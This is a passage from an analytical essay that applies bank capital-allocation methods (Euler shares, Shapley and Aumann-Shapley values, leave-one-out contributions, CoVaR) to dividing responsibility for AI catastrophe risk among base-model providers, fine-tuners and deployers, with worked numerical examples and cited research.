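An analyst could instead calculate each developer's percentage of the total loss in every bad case and average the percentages. In the original example, the two methods agree because both cases cost 120. But if every loss in the second case were twice as large, developer A's Euler share would be 50 out of 180, or 28%, while its average percentage would still be 42%. *A tale of two allocations* (2026) shows that a developer's Euler share is larger than its average percentage exactly when its percentage and the total loss are positively correlated in the worst cases. Euler allocation is therefore better for anyone who cares more about larger catastrophes.

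The choice of risk measure can matter even more. *Some Properties of Euler Capital Allocation* (Holden, 2024) considers two independent investments, each with a 0.75% chance of failing, one of which would lose 200 and the other 100. Many banks measure risk by value-at-risk, the loss that they have no more than a given chance of exceeding. If that chance is set at 1%, the value-at-risk of the two investments together is 100. The Euler share of the investment that could lose 200 is 0, and the other's is 100, because the total loss is exactly 100 only when the smaller investment fails alone. An AI regulator that used this measure could charge nothing to the developer with the larger potential catastrophe. Under expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1% of cases, the shares would be about 150 for the larger investment and 26 for the smaller.

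Once a bank has simulated its possible gains and losses, it can calculate each desk's expected-shortfall share by averaging that desk's losses over the bank's worst simulations. Unlike exact Shapley values, this does not require recalculating the risk for every group of desks. But the averages use few simulations, since the worst 1% of 1,000 is only ten, and Tasche cites research that found estimates of these shares very volatile.

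A desk that makes money when the others lose it can have a negative share. Li and Xing found that the new trading rules made negative shares less common, because the rules limit how far gains on one kind of risk can offset losses on another. An AI developer whose products reduced the damage in the worst cases could also have a negative share.

Economists apply the expected-shortfall formula to separate companies as well as to desks within one bank. Chen, Furman and Lin (2025), in *Static marginal expected shortfall*, say it has been widely used since the 2007–2009 crisis to measure how much individual institutions contribute to the risk of the whole financial system. The actors therefore don't need a common owner, but it must be possible to count their losses separately.

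### Catastrophes with several causes

A bank's losses are already divided among its desks because each trade belongs to one of them. The example of three developers assumed the same for AI, with developer A causing 100 of the damage and developer C causing 20 in the first case. This could be realistic if the worst cases were combinations of separate accidents, but not if they were single attacks that each needed a base model, a fine-tuned version and a deployer's tools. If such an attack causes 120 in damage, no invoice or damage report shows how much belongs to each company. An analyst who wrote down 40 for each would already have chosen an equal split, and Euler allocation would return that same split.

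Tasche warns that the case for Euler allocation depends heavily on losses that add up in this way. For other kinds of risk, he presents a method he developed with Richard Martin. It calculates the average loss for each possible value of some factor, such as the state of the economy, and then finds how much of the total risk this average accounts for. In one of his examples, a loan portfolio can depend on two correlated factors. The method gives each factor a positive impact even when no loans in the portfolio depend on it, because it is correlated with the factor that does cause losses. This would make the method unsafe for attributing an AI catastrophe, because a company that released its models at the same times as a dangerous competitor could receive a share without adding to the risk.

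### Why probabilities don't add up

Probabilities cannot keep doubling, because they stop at 100%. Suppose three independent developers each have the same hazard rate, the expected number of catastrophes over some period. With a total rate H, the joint risk is 1 − e^(−H), and the Euler term of a developer with rate h is

h × e^(−H)

The factor e^(−H) is the chance that no catastrophe happens. A small addition to one developer's activity can change the outcome only in that case, because otherwise the catastrophe would happen anyway.

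| Hazard rate of each developer | Joint risk | Each Euler term | Sum of the terms | Part of the joint risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5.8% | 1.9 points | 5.7 points | 97% |
| 1 | 95.0% | 5.0 points | 14.9 points | 16% |

For small risks, the missing 3% is much smaller than the uncertainty in any real estimate. But when each developer's rate is 1, the Euler terms leave out most of the risk. They are even smaller than the leave-one-out contributions, which are 8.6 percentage points per developer and sum to 25.7 points. Tasche found the opposite order. The order reverses here because the rate at which a developer adds risk falls as the developer grows.

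As with leave-one-out attribution, an analyst can avoid the problem by dividing hazard rates if the developers are independent and each developer's rate is proportional to its activity. When two developers make each other more dangerous, doubling the activity of both can more than double the combined hazard rate.

### Activities without a scale

A bank can buy slightly more or less of most investments, so it can act on an Euler share, which is based on how total risk responds to a small change in a holding. Some AI activities can also be adjusted gradually. A company that runs its model on its own servers can admit more customers, limit what they may do or reserve risky functions for vetted users. But publishing a model's weights is all or nothing, because anyone can then copy them. An Euler share for such a release would describe a small change that nobody can make. The leave-one-out contribution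 instead compares the two options the company had, publishing and not publishing.

Even when an activity has a scale, the share can depend on how the analyst measures that scale. Suppose a developer's risk is 4 and is proportional to its number of users, so its Euler term is 4. If the number of users grows with the square root of the developer's computing power, increasing the computing power by 1% raises the risk by only about 0.5%. An analyst who measures scale by computing power would therefore calculate an Euler term of 2 for the same risk. Banks largely avoid this ambiguity because they measure all their investments in money.

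Euler shares also describe only the present. Holden notes that companies often make commitments they cannot reverse when circumstances change, and recommends averaging the shares over the whole commitment. In one of his examples, a two-year investment returns 4.4% on its assigned capital if the bank considers only its present portfolio, but an average of 5.1% if the calculation allows for likely changes in the second year. Publishing an AI model is a commitment with no end date. When the base provider in the supply chain releases its model, it adds a risk of 1, but its Euler term grows to 10 after the other two companies start building on it.

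### The three-actor example and the Aumann-Shapley value

To apply the formula to the supply chain, let b, f and d be the participation of the base provider, the fine-tuner and the deployer, each between 0 and 1. A value of 0.5 could mean that the company takes part half of the time, independently of the others. The interaction terms then give the risk in chances in 10,000 per year:

R = b + 3bf + bd + 5bfd

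With every company participating fully, the Euler terms are

- base provider: b × (1 + 3f + d + 5fd) = 10
- fine-tuner: f × (3b + 5bd) = 8
- deployer: d × (b + 5bf) = 6

These are the leave-one-out contributions, and they again add up to 24 instead of 10. The two methods match here because the risk changes linearly with each company's participation. If the fine-tuner cuts its participation by a tenth, the risk falls by 0.8, and if it withdraws completely, the risk falls by 8. For the bank's desks, the risk changed nonlinearly, so the two methods gave different results.

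Euler's theorem also explains the total of 24. The base provider's own term, b, has degree one. The terms that involve two companies have degree two, because doubling both companies' participation quadruples them, and the term for all three has degree three. Multiplying each amount by its degree and adding the results gives the sum of the Euler terms, 1 × 1 + 2 × (3 + 1) + 3 × 5 = 24.

Taking a root makes some risk measures suitable for Euler allocation. Variance quadruples when a bank doubles all its investments, but its square root, the standard deviation, only doubles. *Capital allocation and tail central moments for the multivariate normal mean-variance mixture* (2026) does the same for a family of measures based on powers of the worst losses, taking the corresponding root before applying Euler allocation. No single root would work for the supply-chain formula, because it mixes terms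 of degrees one, two and three.

The Aumann-Shapley value, named after the game theorists Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, does work for such a mixture. Imagine that all three companies increase their participation together from 0 to 1. At each level t, the calculation records how fast the risk would rise with each company's participation. The company's share is the average of these rates over the whole path, multiplied by its actual scale, which is 1 here:

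| Participation of all three | Base provider: 1 + 4t + 5t² | Fine-tuner: 3t + 5t² | Deployer: t + 5t² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4.25 | 2.75 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Average over all levels | 4.67 | 3.17 | 2.17 |

The averages add up to 10, because they account for all the risk that appears as participation grows from 0 to 1. Euler allocation uses only the rates at full participation. For a measure of degree one, the rates would be the same at every level above zero, so the Aumann-Shapley value would equal the Euler share.

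In this example, the Aumann-Shapley values equal the Shapley values because both methods split each term equally among its members. The Shapley values do this by averaging over every order of joining. For the Aumann-Shapley values, the average of t between 0 and 1 is 1/2 and the average of t² is 1/3, so each member of a two-company term receives half of it and each member of the three-company term receives a third.

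The two methods can give different shares. Suppose two independent developers have hazard rates of 2 and 1, so that the joint risk is again 95.0%. The Shapley values, which treat each developer as either present or absent, are 59.1 and 35.9 percentage points. If each developer's hazard rate instead grows in proportion to its activity, the Aumann-Shapley values are 63.3 and 31.7 points, in proportion to the rates. An analyst must therefore decide whether half participation means working half as much or having a 50% chance of taking part at all.

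Aumann-Shapley values add up to the total risk, but they can misstate the effect of a small change. Cutting the fine-tuner's activity by a tenth would reduce the risk by 0.8, as its Euler term correctly predicts, whereas a tenth of its Aumann-Shapley value of 3.17 is only 0.32. A regulator that wants to know the effect of a small change should use the Euler terms and accept that they do not add up to the total risk. The Aumann-Shapley value also requires estimates of the risk at lower levels of participation, which are as hypothetical as estimates of the risk from groups that never existed by themselves.

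### Proposals for AI

Banerjee and Raju include the Euler formula in CENTRY, their framework for monitoring an AI system's risk while it operates. CENTRY rates the risk of the system's datasets, hardware and models, and treats the total risk as a function of the three ratings. A component's share is its rating multiplied by the rate at which the total rises with that rating, divided by the total. The shares add up to 100% if the total risk is smooth and homogeneous of degree one. If a higher rating never lowers the total risk, no share is negative.

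Banerjee and Raju call homogeneity a modelling assumption and say it can be reasonable for models deliberately built to be additive or nearly so. Homogeneity alone does not rule out interactions. If the total were the square root of the product of the data and model ratings, it would be zero if either component were missing, yet it would double when both ratings doubled. But if the total were the product itself, doubling both ratings would quadruple it, and the shares would add up to 200%. One of their further results assumes that components never make each other more dangerous, which would exclude complementary risk.

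CENTRY must also estimate the ratings, using only the system's observable behaviour. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that this can fail when problems with the data, the hardware and the model have similar effects. Shares that add up to exactly 100% would then look more precise than the ratings used to calculate them. The framework divides risk among the parts of one system, so a regulator would still have to decide which company is responsible for each part.

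Nagaraj and Lee, two US Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, question the comparison with banks more fundamentally. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), they argue that AI agents have no equivalent of bank capital, for three reasons. First, bank losses are all in money, but there is no agreed way to convert a leaked customer record, a mistaken payment and a broken rule into a common unit. Second, a dollar of capital can cover any kind of loss, whereas a company cannot use human reviewers in place of a system for undoing mistakes. Third, a reserve helps only if someone can make good the loss later, which is impossible for some harms, such as the theft of secret data. Instead of a single number, they calculate every combination of safeguards that would make an AI system acceptable.

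The lack of a common unit also affects leave-one-out attribution and Shapley values, since they too divide a single number. An analyst can partly avoid the problem by defining one kind of catastrophe and dividing only its probability, but this ignores every other kind of harm. Irreversible harm is a smaller problem for attribution, because a risk of 10 in 10,000 per year can have several contributors whether or not anyone could repair the damage. Irreversibility does weaken the analogy with a bank, which divides its capital because that capital will pay for the losses.

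If AI developers insured each other, they would have real capital to divide. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers a mutual insurer, a company owned by its customers, for the few developers at the frontier. Such an insurer would have to hold capital against very large claims and decide how much each member should contribute. If its risk came mainly from separate accidents at different developers, Euler shares of the expected shortfall would suit it well. Before it could use them for accidents with several causes, it would need another rule for assigning the losses.

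### Doubts about allocating capital at all

Some researchers doubt that even financial companies should allocate capital in this way. Tasche mentions a 2006 paper by Walter Schwaiger that criticised Euler allocation as incompatible with how large institutions leave risk management to their units. One difficulty is that a unit's share depends on what the other units do. If desk B in the earlier example doubled in size, desk A's share would fall from 1.8 to 1.05, although desk A had changed nothing. In the AI supply chain, the fine-tuner's Euler term would fall from 8 to 3 if the deployer stopped. A manager or company that must answer for its share may find such changes hard to accept or plan for.

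Helmut Gründl and Hato Schmeiser went further in *Capital Allocation for Insurance Companies: What Good Is It?* (2007), which, by Tasche's account, found that insurance companies do not need capital allocation at all. There is a good case for this view when one company makes all the decisions. An insurer considering a new line of business can compare its total profit and risk with and without that line, which does not require dividing the total. An AI regulator deciding whether to allow a release could likewise estimate the joint risk with and without it.

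The objection is weaker when separate companies have to pay into a common fund. Leave-one-out charges could raise far too much or far too little, so the fund would still need a rule for dividing the total cost among the companies.

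## Why the methods disagree and when shares can add up

The three methods sometimes give identical shares and sometimes differ by a factor of ten. The table compares them in four cases, and only the chain is new. In the chain, three companies together produce a risk of 6 in 10,000, and no smaller group produces any.

| Case | Joint risk | Leave-one-out contributions | Shapley values | Euler terms |
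|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories, additive risk | 5 | 2, 3 (sum 5) | 2, 3 (sum 5) | 2, 3 (sum 5) |
| Three rival developers | 89.28% | 2.88 each (sum 8.64) | 29.76 each (sum 89.28) | 2.88 each (sum 8.64) |
| Chain of three necessary actors | 6 | 6 each (sum 18) | 2 each (sum 6) | 6 each (sum 18) |
| Base provider, fine-tuner, deployer | 10 | 10, 8, 6 (sum 24) | 4.67, 3.17, 2.17 (sum 10) | 10, 8, 6 (sum 24) |

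In the Euler terms here, an actor's scale is its chance of taking part, so each term equals the actor's leave-one-out contribution in every row. If scale measured effort instead, so that a rival developer working half as hard had half the hazard rate of finishing, each developer's Euler term would be 1.16 points instead of 2.88.

The interaction terms explain the pattern. Shapley values divide each term once among its members, whereas leave-one-out attribution gives the whole term to every member. With |S| for the number of actors in group S, the leave-one-out contributions therefore miss the joint risk by

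the sum, over every group S, of (|S| − 1) × m(S)

In the supply chain, the sum is 3 + 1 + 2 × 5 = 14, which is the difference between 24 and 10. For the rival developers, each pair has a term of 86.4 − 72 − 72 = −57.6, and the term for all three is 46.08. The sum is 3 × (−57.6) + 2 × 46.08 = −80.64, so the contributions fall 80.64 points short of the total.

All the methods agree when every interaction term is zero, and nearly agree when the terms are small relative to the joint risk. Three independent developers that each pose a 1% risk have leave-one-out contributions of 0.98 points and Shapley values of 0.99. At 50% each, the figures are 12.5 and 29.2. A small joint risk doesn't guarantee agreement, however. The chain's joint risk is only 0.06%, but its leave-one-out contributions are three times its Shapley values because all of the risk comes from interaction.

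With two actors, the gap between an actor's leave-one-out contribution and its Shapley value is half the interaction term. Publishing both figures therefore shows how much the result depends on the method.

### Two ways to divide the same total

Shapley values and Euler shares can differ even when both add up to the total risk. Suppose two developers face two possible bad years, and a regulator measures risk by the worst loss, in billions of dollars.

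| | Developer A | Developer B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bad year | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Second bad year | 0 | 80 | 80 |

The worst total is 120. Each developer's own worst loss is 80, so the risk function v(S) is the same for both, and each has a Shapley value of 60. The Euler shares are 80 and 40, because those are the losses in the year with the worst total. Euler allocation depends on whose losses occur in the worst case, which v(S) does not include.

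This conflict is general. *On the Impossibility of Fair Risk Allocation* (Csóka and Pintér, 2015) cites a proof by Buch and Dorfleitner that Euler allocation is guaranteed to give equal shares to actors with equal contributions only if the risk measure is linear. With a linear measure, combining activities never reduces risk, and the methods assign the same shares.

### Risk that passes through other companies

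Banks lend to each other, so one bank's failure can cause losses at another. Several economists had measured a bank's importance by the loss its creditors could expect in a crisis, which is the Euler form of expected shortfall. In *Measuring the systemic importance of interconnected banks*, Drehmann and Tarashev (2011) compared this measure with a Shapley value that also counts the losses a bank causes elsewhere.

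Drehmann and Tarashev's model has nine banks. Each owes 87 units to outside creditors, such as depositors, and has 5 units of its own money to absorb losses. Each also has a 0.42% chance of failing because of its own investments. In some versions, one bank at the center of the network borrows 8 units from each of four others, lends 8 units to each of four others, or does both. If a borrower fails, its lenders lose money and may fail too. Drehmann and Tarashev simulated a million sets of shocks and calculated the outside creditors' average loss in the worst 1%. They left out the banks' losses on loans to each other because including them would have counted the same damage twice.

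The Shapley values come from recalculating the chain of failures for every group of banks. If a bank was absent, the others put the money they would have lent it into a safe asset and borrowed elsewhere instead of from it. Removing a bank therefore also removed the risk it passed on. The figures are percentages of everything the nine banks owe to outside creditors.

| What the centre does | Expected shortfall | Bank | Expected loss in a crisis | Shapley value |
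|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loans between banks | 4.01 | Every bank | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Borrows from four banks | 4.95 | Centre | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| | | Each lender | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Lends to four banks | 5.16 | Centre | 1.63 | 1.06 |
| | | Each borrower | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Borrows from four and lends to four | 7.73 | Centre | 1.78 | 2.06 |
| | | Each lender to the centre | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| | | Each borrower from the centre | 0.49 | 0.71 |

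When the centre only borrows, it is the only source of contagion. But it ranks by expected loss just below the banks that lend to it, at 0.64 against 0.66, a gap too small to mean much. It ranks first by Shapley value, more than 60% above them.

If the centre fails and brings down a lender, the lender's depositors suffer the loss, so the expected-loss method assigns it to the lender. The Shapley value instead splits the extra risk from each loan equally between borrower and lender. The four loans to the centre raise the system's expected shortfall by 0.94. An equal split would give the centre 0.47 and each lender about 0.12, close to the actual increases of 0.45 and 0.11.

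A centre that both borrows and lends has a Shapley value of 2.06, more than the sum of the values for the two roles held separately (0.90 and 1.06). It connects banks that don't deal with each other directly, so a failure on one side can reach the other. A clearing house is the extreme case. It only passes money between banks and has no outside creditors. Its expected loss in a crisis is exactly 0, but its Shapley value is 0.22.

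An AI company that sells its model only to other developers is in a similar position. A flaw in the model could harm the customers of every company that builds on it, but counting harm by the product in which it occurred would give the provider a share near zero. Allmendinger and colleagues' equal split of incidents among deployers works roughly this way, since it leaves out companies that supplied only a component. It is a reasonable way to count incidents but a poor guide to which company's safety work would prevent the most harm.

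The Shapley formula alone does not correct this. Drehmann and Tarashev also tested an earlier method that averages over groups of banks but keeps each bank's losses as they were in the full network. Under that method, the borrowing centre's share was 0.62 and each lender's was 0.64, almost the same as under the expected-loss method. In the AI case, an analyst who removes the base provider must also remove the harm that its model causes through other companies' products.

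That requires knowing who supplies whom. For 20 large international banks, the researchers had balance sheets from the end of 2009 but no public record of which banks had lent to which. They built two possible networks, one that spread each bank's loans widely and one that concentrated them. The total risk was almost the same, 4.3% and 4.4%, but one bank's Shapley value rose from 0.15 in the first network to 0.25 in the second. Another bank's rose from 0.09 to 0.12, even though its own chance of failing through contagion fell, because it posed a greater danger to other banks. AI supply chains are at least as hard to observe, and there are no records like balance sheets for the flaws that pass along them.

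### Actors that reduce the risk of others

The methods also give different shares to actors that offset other actors' risks. Scaringi and Bianchetti compared Shapley, Euler and proportional allocation, which scales stand-alone risks to fit the total, for five imaginary trading units with equal stand-alone risk. Four tended to gain and lose together, with a correlation of 30% between each pair. The fifth was a hedge, which tended to gain when the others lost and had a correlation of −30% with each of them. The shares below follow from these correlations, and the leave-one-out contributions are added for comparison.

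| Method | Hedging unit | Each other unit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Shapley | 5.3% | 23.7% | 100% |
| Euler | −3.2% | 25.8% | 100% |
| Leave-one-out | −10.7% | 19.7% | 68% |

Proportional allocation does not account for the hedge. The Shapley value cuts the hedging unit's share by 73% but keeps it positive, because in some orders the unit joins before there is much risk to offset. The unit adds all its stand-alone risk if it joins first and a little if it joins second, and it lowers the total only if it joins third or later. Euler allocation depends only on the complete group, where a slightly larger hedge would reduce the risk, so the unit receives a credit. Leave-one-out attribution gives the largest credit because it counts the whole hedge, and the first part of a hedge removes more risk than the last.

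In another of Scaringi and Bianchetti's tests, one unit moved against the others more strongly, and its Shapley value was negative too. A very small unit can also have a slightly negative share. Still, they found Euler allocation more likely to produce negative shares when units offset each other.

The next test applied the methods to a realistic trading book with hundreds of thousands of financial instruments, divided at the top level into four desks. The desk with the largest stand-alone risk also offset the other large desks' losses under stressed market conditions, so its leave-one-out contribution was negligible. Proportional allocation gave this desk the largest share, and the Shapley value gave it a smaller one. Two approximate versions of Euler allocation gave very different results from the other methods, and the researchers judged them poor substitutes for true Euler shares.

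Scaringi and Bianchetti conclude that Shapley values offer the best compromise. But the evidence against Euler allocation is weaker than it looks, because they measured the trading book's risk with value-at-risk, for which Euler shares are hard to estimate. In a simpler test with expected shortfall, the Euler estimates converged to the correct answer.

A developer of defensive AI could be a hedge in this sense if its products limited the damage from other developers' models. Proportional allocation would assign it a share based on the risk its own products pose, with no credit for the damage they prevent. A regulator that wants more such products has a reason to prefer the Euler share, because it measures how slightly expanding them would change total risk.

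### The no-undercut condition

A trading desk might reasonably object to paying for more risk than it would have as an independent firm. Denault (2001), in *Coherent allocation of risk capital*, began with requirements that a fair allocation should meet and then looked for methods that satisfy them. One of these requirements is the no-undercut condition: no group of actors may pay more than the risk it would produce on its own. In symbols, for every group S,

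the sum of the shares of the members of S ≤ v(S)

In game theory, the core is the set of allocations that meet this no-undercut condition and add up to the total. *Capital Allocation Rules and the No-Undercut Property* (Canna, Centrone and Rosazza Gianin, 2021) describes it as a test of stability, since no group could lower its cost by splitting off. The paper treats no-undercut as the main property of a capital allocation and notes that the shares need not always add up to the total.

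The condition also sets a minimum. If everyone except one actor pays no more than they would produce without it, that actor must pay at least the difference, which is its leave-one-out contribution. Every share therefore lies between the leave-one-out contribution and the stand-alone risk:

| Actor | Leave-one-out contribution (minimum) | Stand-alone risk (maximum) | Is a share possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
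| Bank desk A, $ million | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Each rival developer, points | 2.88 | 72 | Yes |
| Fine-tuner in the supply chain | 8 | 0 | No |

For the bank desk, both the Euler share of 1.8 and the Shapley value of 2 are within the limits. For the fine-tuner, the minimum is above the maximum. The condition caps the base provider's share at 1 and the other two companies' shares at 0, so the shares can total at most 1, while the joint risk is 10. Whenever actors together produce more risk than the sum of their stand-alone risks, any allocation that covers the total must assign at least one actor more risk than that actor would produce alone.

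Even without such a gap, the condition can fail for larger groups. Suppose three companies each produce a risk of 4 alone, any two produce 5, and all three produce 8. Combining groups always produces less risk than the sum of their separate risks, since 5 is less than 4 + 4 and 8 is less than 5 + 4. But each pair's shares can total at most 5. Adding the limits for the three pairs counts each company twice, so the three companies' shares can total at most 15/2 = 7.5, which is less than 8. The mathematicians Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley proved that a test of this kind, applied to every possible weighting of the groups, shows exactly when a suitable allocation exists.

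For complementary risk, the reverse condition is more useful. It requires each group's shares to add up to at least the risk the group would produce on its own, which prevents companies from shifting risk they could cause by themselves onto others. Under this condition, the fine-tuner's share can be anything from 0 to 8. The Shapley values meet the condition for every group in the supply chain. For instance, the base provider and fine-tuner would produce 4 by themselves, and their shares total 7.83. Shapley values always meet the condition when no interaction term is negative, because each group is then assigned all the terms that involve only its members, plus part of the terms it shares with other actors.

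The argument about splitting off also applies less well to AI companies than to an insurance pool that members can leave. A developer that refuses to join a compensation fund still operates alongside its rivals and partners, so refusing does not reduce its risk to the stand-alone level. Csóka and Pintér mention the same doubt about applying the argument to the divisions of a firm.

### An impossibility theorem

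Even where the no-undercut condition can be met, it may conflict with good incentives. Csóka and Pintér proved that no allocation rule can always satisfy this condition, full allocation and strong monotonicity together. Strong monotonicity is Young's requirement that a division's charge must not rise if its contribution to every group falls or stays the same.

The theorem applies to rules that assign one set of shares to each allocation problem with a coherent risk measure. A coherent measure is sub-additive and homogeneous of degree one, like those in Tasche's results. It also meets two other conditions: a position that never has a worse result than another is not riskier, and adding a guaranteed sum of money to a position reduces its risk by that sum. Expected shortfall meets all four conditions. With two divisions, the Shapley value satisfies both requirements, so the conflict arises only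 with three or more.

To prove this, Csóka and Pintér first show that, even for coherent measures alone, the Shapley value is the only rule that combines full allocation, strong monotonicity and equal treatment of divisions with equal contributions. They then give an example in which the Shapley value breaks the no-undercut condition. Finally, they show that dropping equal treatment does not help. If a rule met the other requirements without it, averaging that rule's results over every way of relabelling the divisions would produce a rule that still meets them and also treats equal divisions equally, which the first two steps rule out.

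The example for the second step has three divisions. With a fixed loss of 1 added to each, to keep the figures positive, the risks are:

| Group | Risk | Shapley charge |
|---|---|---|
| Each division alone | 1 | 5/6 for division 1, 1/3 for 2, 5/6 for 3 |
| Divisions 1 and 2 | 1 | 7/6 |
| Divisions 2 and 3 | 1 | 7/6 |
| Divisions 1 and 3 | 2 | 5/3 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |

Division 2 can offset the risk of either of the other two divisions, but not both at once. Divisions 1 and 2 are together charged 7/6, which violates the no-undercut condition because their risk as a separate firm would be only 1. The condition is met only if divisions 1, 2 and 3 are charged 1, 0 and 1.

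A second example shows that insisting on the no-undercut condition can reward a division for performing worse, or for reporting that it did. A firm has five divisions and measures risk by its worst loss. When division 2's result in one scenario worsens by 3, the whole firm's risk rises by 1. Only one allocation satisfies the condition before the change and only one after it, and division 2's charge is 1 lower in the second.

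The theorem doesn't show that every problem has this conflict. Csóka and Pintér cite simulations of random problems with three or four divisions, in which the Shapley value broke the no-undercut condition about 40–60% of the time. Random problems may not resemble real portfolios, let alone AI developers, but the conflict is clearly not rare. Csóka and Pintér say that one requirement must be dropped. The Shapley value satisfies strong monotonicity, while the nucleolus, a rule that makes the largest complaint of any group as small as possible, satisfies the no-undercut condition.

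For a levy on AI developers, strong monotonicity seems the better condition to keep. Without it, a developer could reduce its charge by making its model more dangerous, which would defeat the purpose of the levy. Without the no-undercut condition, a group might pay somewhat more than its stand-alone risk, which gives it grounds to complain but no harmful incentive. The theorem doesn't apply to the supply chain, because the risk there is not coherent in this sense. If all interaction terms in the supply chain remain zero or positive, the Shapley value satisfies both strong monotonicity and the reversed version of the no-undercut condition.

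### Measures that do not try to add up

Some measures of an institution's importance are not shares of the system's risk. The best-known is CoVaR, which Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier introduced in 2008. It is the value-at-risk of the financial system given that a particular institution is in distress. Economists usually compare it with the system's value-at-risk given that the institution is in its normal state. Drehmann and Tarashev leave such measures out of their comparison because the measures are not designed to divide the system's risk, so they do not add up to it.

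Suppose three AI developers use the same flawed component. In a normal year, their total losses have a 1% chance of exceeding $10 billion. In a year when any one of them has a serious failure, their total losses have a 1% chance of exceeding $50 billion, because the same flaw is probably affecting the others. Each developer's score is the difference, $40 billion. Adding the three scores gives $120 billion, which is meaningless as a total because it counts the same flaw three times.

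The individual score is still useful because a regulator that learns of a failure at one developer would know to prepare for losses of up to $50 billion. But CoVaR measures which events tend to happen together, not whether one causes another. If the component came from a fourth company, closing any one of the three developers would leave the other two just as exposed, even though the closed developer had a high score. CoVaR therefore suits emergency planning and early warning better than charging companies or deciding which of them to restrict.

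### Matching the method to the decision

The fine-tuner in the supply chain can have three different figures for the same activity, each of which answers a practical question:

| Decision | Method | Result for the fine-tuner |
|---|---|---|
| Should the company stop while the others continue? | Leave-one-out | Risk falls by 8 |
| How much of a fund for the whole risk should it pay? | Shapley | A share of 3.17 out of 10 |
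| Should it reduce its activity by a tenth? | Euler term | Risk falls by 0.8 |

A figure that suits one of these decisions can be wrong for another. A Shapley charge, like the deployer's rescaled share in the earlier example, can be so low that a service stays open when it should close. Leave-one-out charges would prevent this, but they would collect a total of 24 to cover a risk of 10.

A regulator could separate the two purposes. It could charge each company its leave-one-out contribution, put 10 of the total into the fund and spend the other 14 on something that doesn't depend on the companies' current decisions, such as public safety research. Refunding each company's overpayment would cancel the incentive. For the three rival developers, leave-one-out charges would cover less than a tenth of the risk, and the regulator would have to raise the rest through fixed fees.

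Euler shares of the expected shortfall can replace Shapley values for dividing a fixed total if each loss clearly belongs to one company. They also meet the no-undercut condition. If losses pass from one company to another, the Shapley value is more suitable, provided the analyst can estimate what would happen without each company.

An Euler term is reliable for steering activity only when the changes are small. When scale measures effort, a rival developer's term of 1.16 points predicts that a 10% cut in that developer's effort would lower the risk by 0.12 points, close to the exact reduction of 0.13. For a complete exit, the same term predicts a reduction of 1.16 points, but the risk would fall by 2.88.

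## Splitting responsibility between base model, fine-tuning and deployment

The supply-chain example used invented risk levels for the base model and the fine-tuned model, each with and without a deployer's tools. For a real product, testers can measure something related to these levels, because earlier versions of the model often still exist.

### Testing each version of a model

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose that companies keep a copy of the base model and run it through the same tests as the modified version. If the base model doesn't behave harmfully under standard conditions, they think it reasonable to blame the customisation. In the three-actor example, fine-tuning raises the risk from 1 to 4 before the deployer adds any tools, so this comparison would assign the increase of 3 to the fine-tuner. But that increase also depends on the base model, which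 could easily pass the test even if it had dangerous abilities behind weak safeguards.

Testing the deployer's tools as well means testing four versions. In the example, the base model has a risk of 1 alone and 2 with tools, while the fine-tuned model has a risk of 4 alone and 10 with tools. Every group without a base model has a risk of 0, so these four results complete the risk function, from which the Shapley values can be calculated. Cursor could run such tests on Composer 2, since it has Kimi K2.5, its own trained version and the tools. The tests would measure abilities rather than the probability of a catastrophe, but they would at least show whether the contributions interact.

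Comparing saved versions doesn't work as well for the early stages of training. A version of Composer 2 saved between its extra training on code and its reinforcement learning would show what the reinforcement learning added. To find the effect of the extra training on code, Cursor would have to repeat the reinforcement learning on a model without it, which could be very expensive.

### Estimating a stage's effect without retraining

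Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, developed a way to estimate a training stage's effect on the final model without retraining. They define the effect as the final model's behaviour minus the behaviour it would have had if that stage's updates had been skipped and all other stages had gone ahead. This is leave-one-out attribution applied to stages. They usually measure behaviour as the log probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

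Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in many small updates. The estimate for a single update takes three steps:

1. Record how far the update moved the parameters.
2. Carry that difference forward through every later update. Each one depends on the parameters it starts from, so it can shrink or enlarge the difference. The calculation uses the curvature of the training error (how quickly its slope changes) and the settings of the training algorithm.
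3. Multiply the difference that remains at the end by the rate at which the behaviour changes with each parameter.

The estimate for a stage is the sum of the estimates for its updates. The first two steps don't depend on the test question, so an analyst can do them once and reuse the result for every question.

In a simple example, a model has one parameter, which starts at 0 and equals its behaviour score. Base training has two updates, each moving the parameter halfway towards 8, first to 4 and then to 6. Fine-tuning has one update, which moves it halfway towards 2, so it ends at 4. Each update also halves the effect of every earlier update. The first base update moved the parameter by 4, and the two later updates halve this effect to 2 and then to 1. The second base update moved it by 2, which fine-tuning halves to 1. The estimated effect of base training is therefore 1 + 1 = 2.

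Without base training, fine-tuning would have moved the parameter from 0 to 1 instead of leaving it at 4, so the true effect is 3. The estimate is too low because it adds up the effects of removing each base update separately, and when only one is missing, the other partly makes up for it. Making the updates smaller would not necessarily close this gap, which depends on how strongly earlier updates in a stage affect later ones. Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on the estimation error, but their proof carries the whole stage forward as one block, which would give the correct 3 here. The limit therefore doesn't cover the error from adding up separate updates.

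Even the true effects of the stages don't add up to the whole change:

| Method | Base training | Fine-tuning | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change during each stage | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| True effect of skipping the stage | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Sum of single-update estimates | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 4.5 | −0.5 | 4 |

Base training alone would give a score of 6 and fine-tuning alone 1, but together they give 4, so their interaction term is −3. Measuring each stage's contribution by skipping it counts this term twice, as any leave-one-out method does. The changes in score during each stage do add up to the total score, but using them as shares amounts to a Shapley calculation restricted to the historical order. This credits base training with everything that fine-tuning later undid.

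Shapley values can also divide the benefits of AI. Mulligan (2026) used them to separate developers' contributions from the public's. These shares don't carry over to risk, because a group may make a model much more useful without making it much more dangerous.

### Experiments on digits, faces and comments

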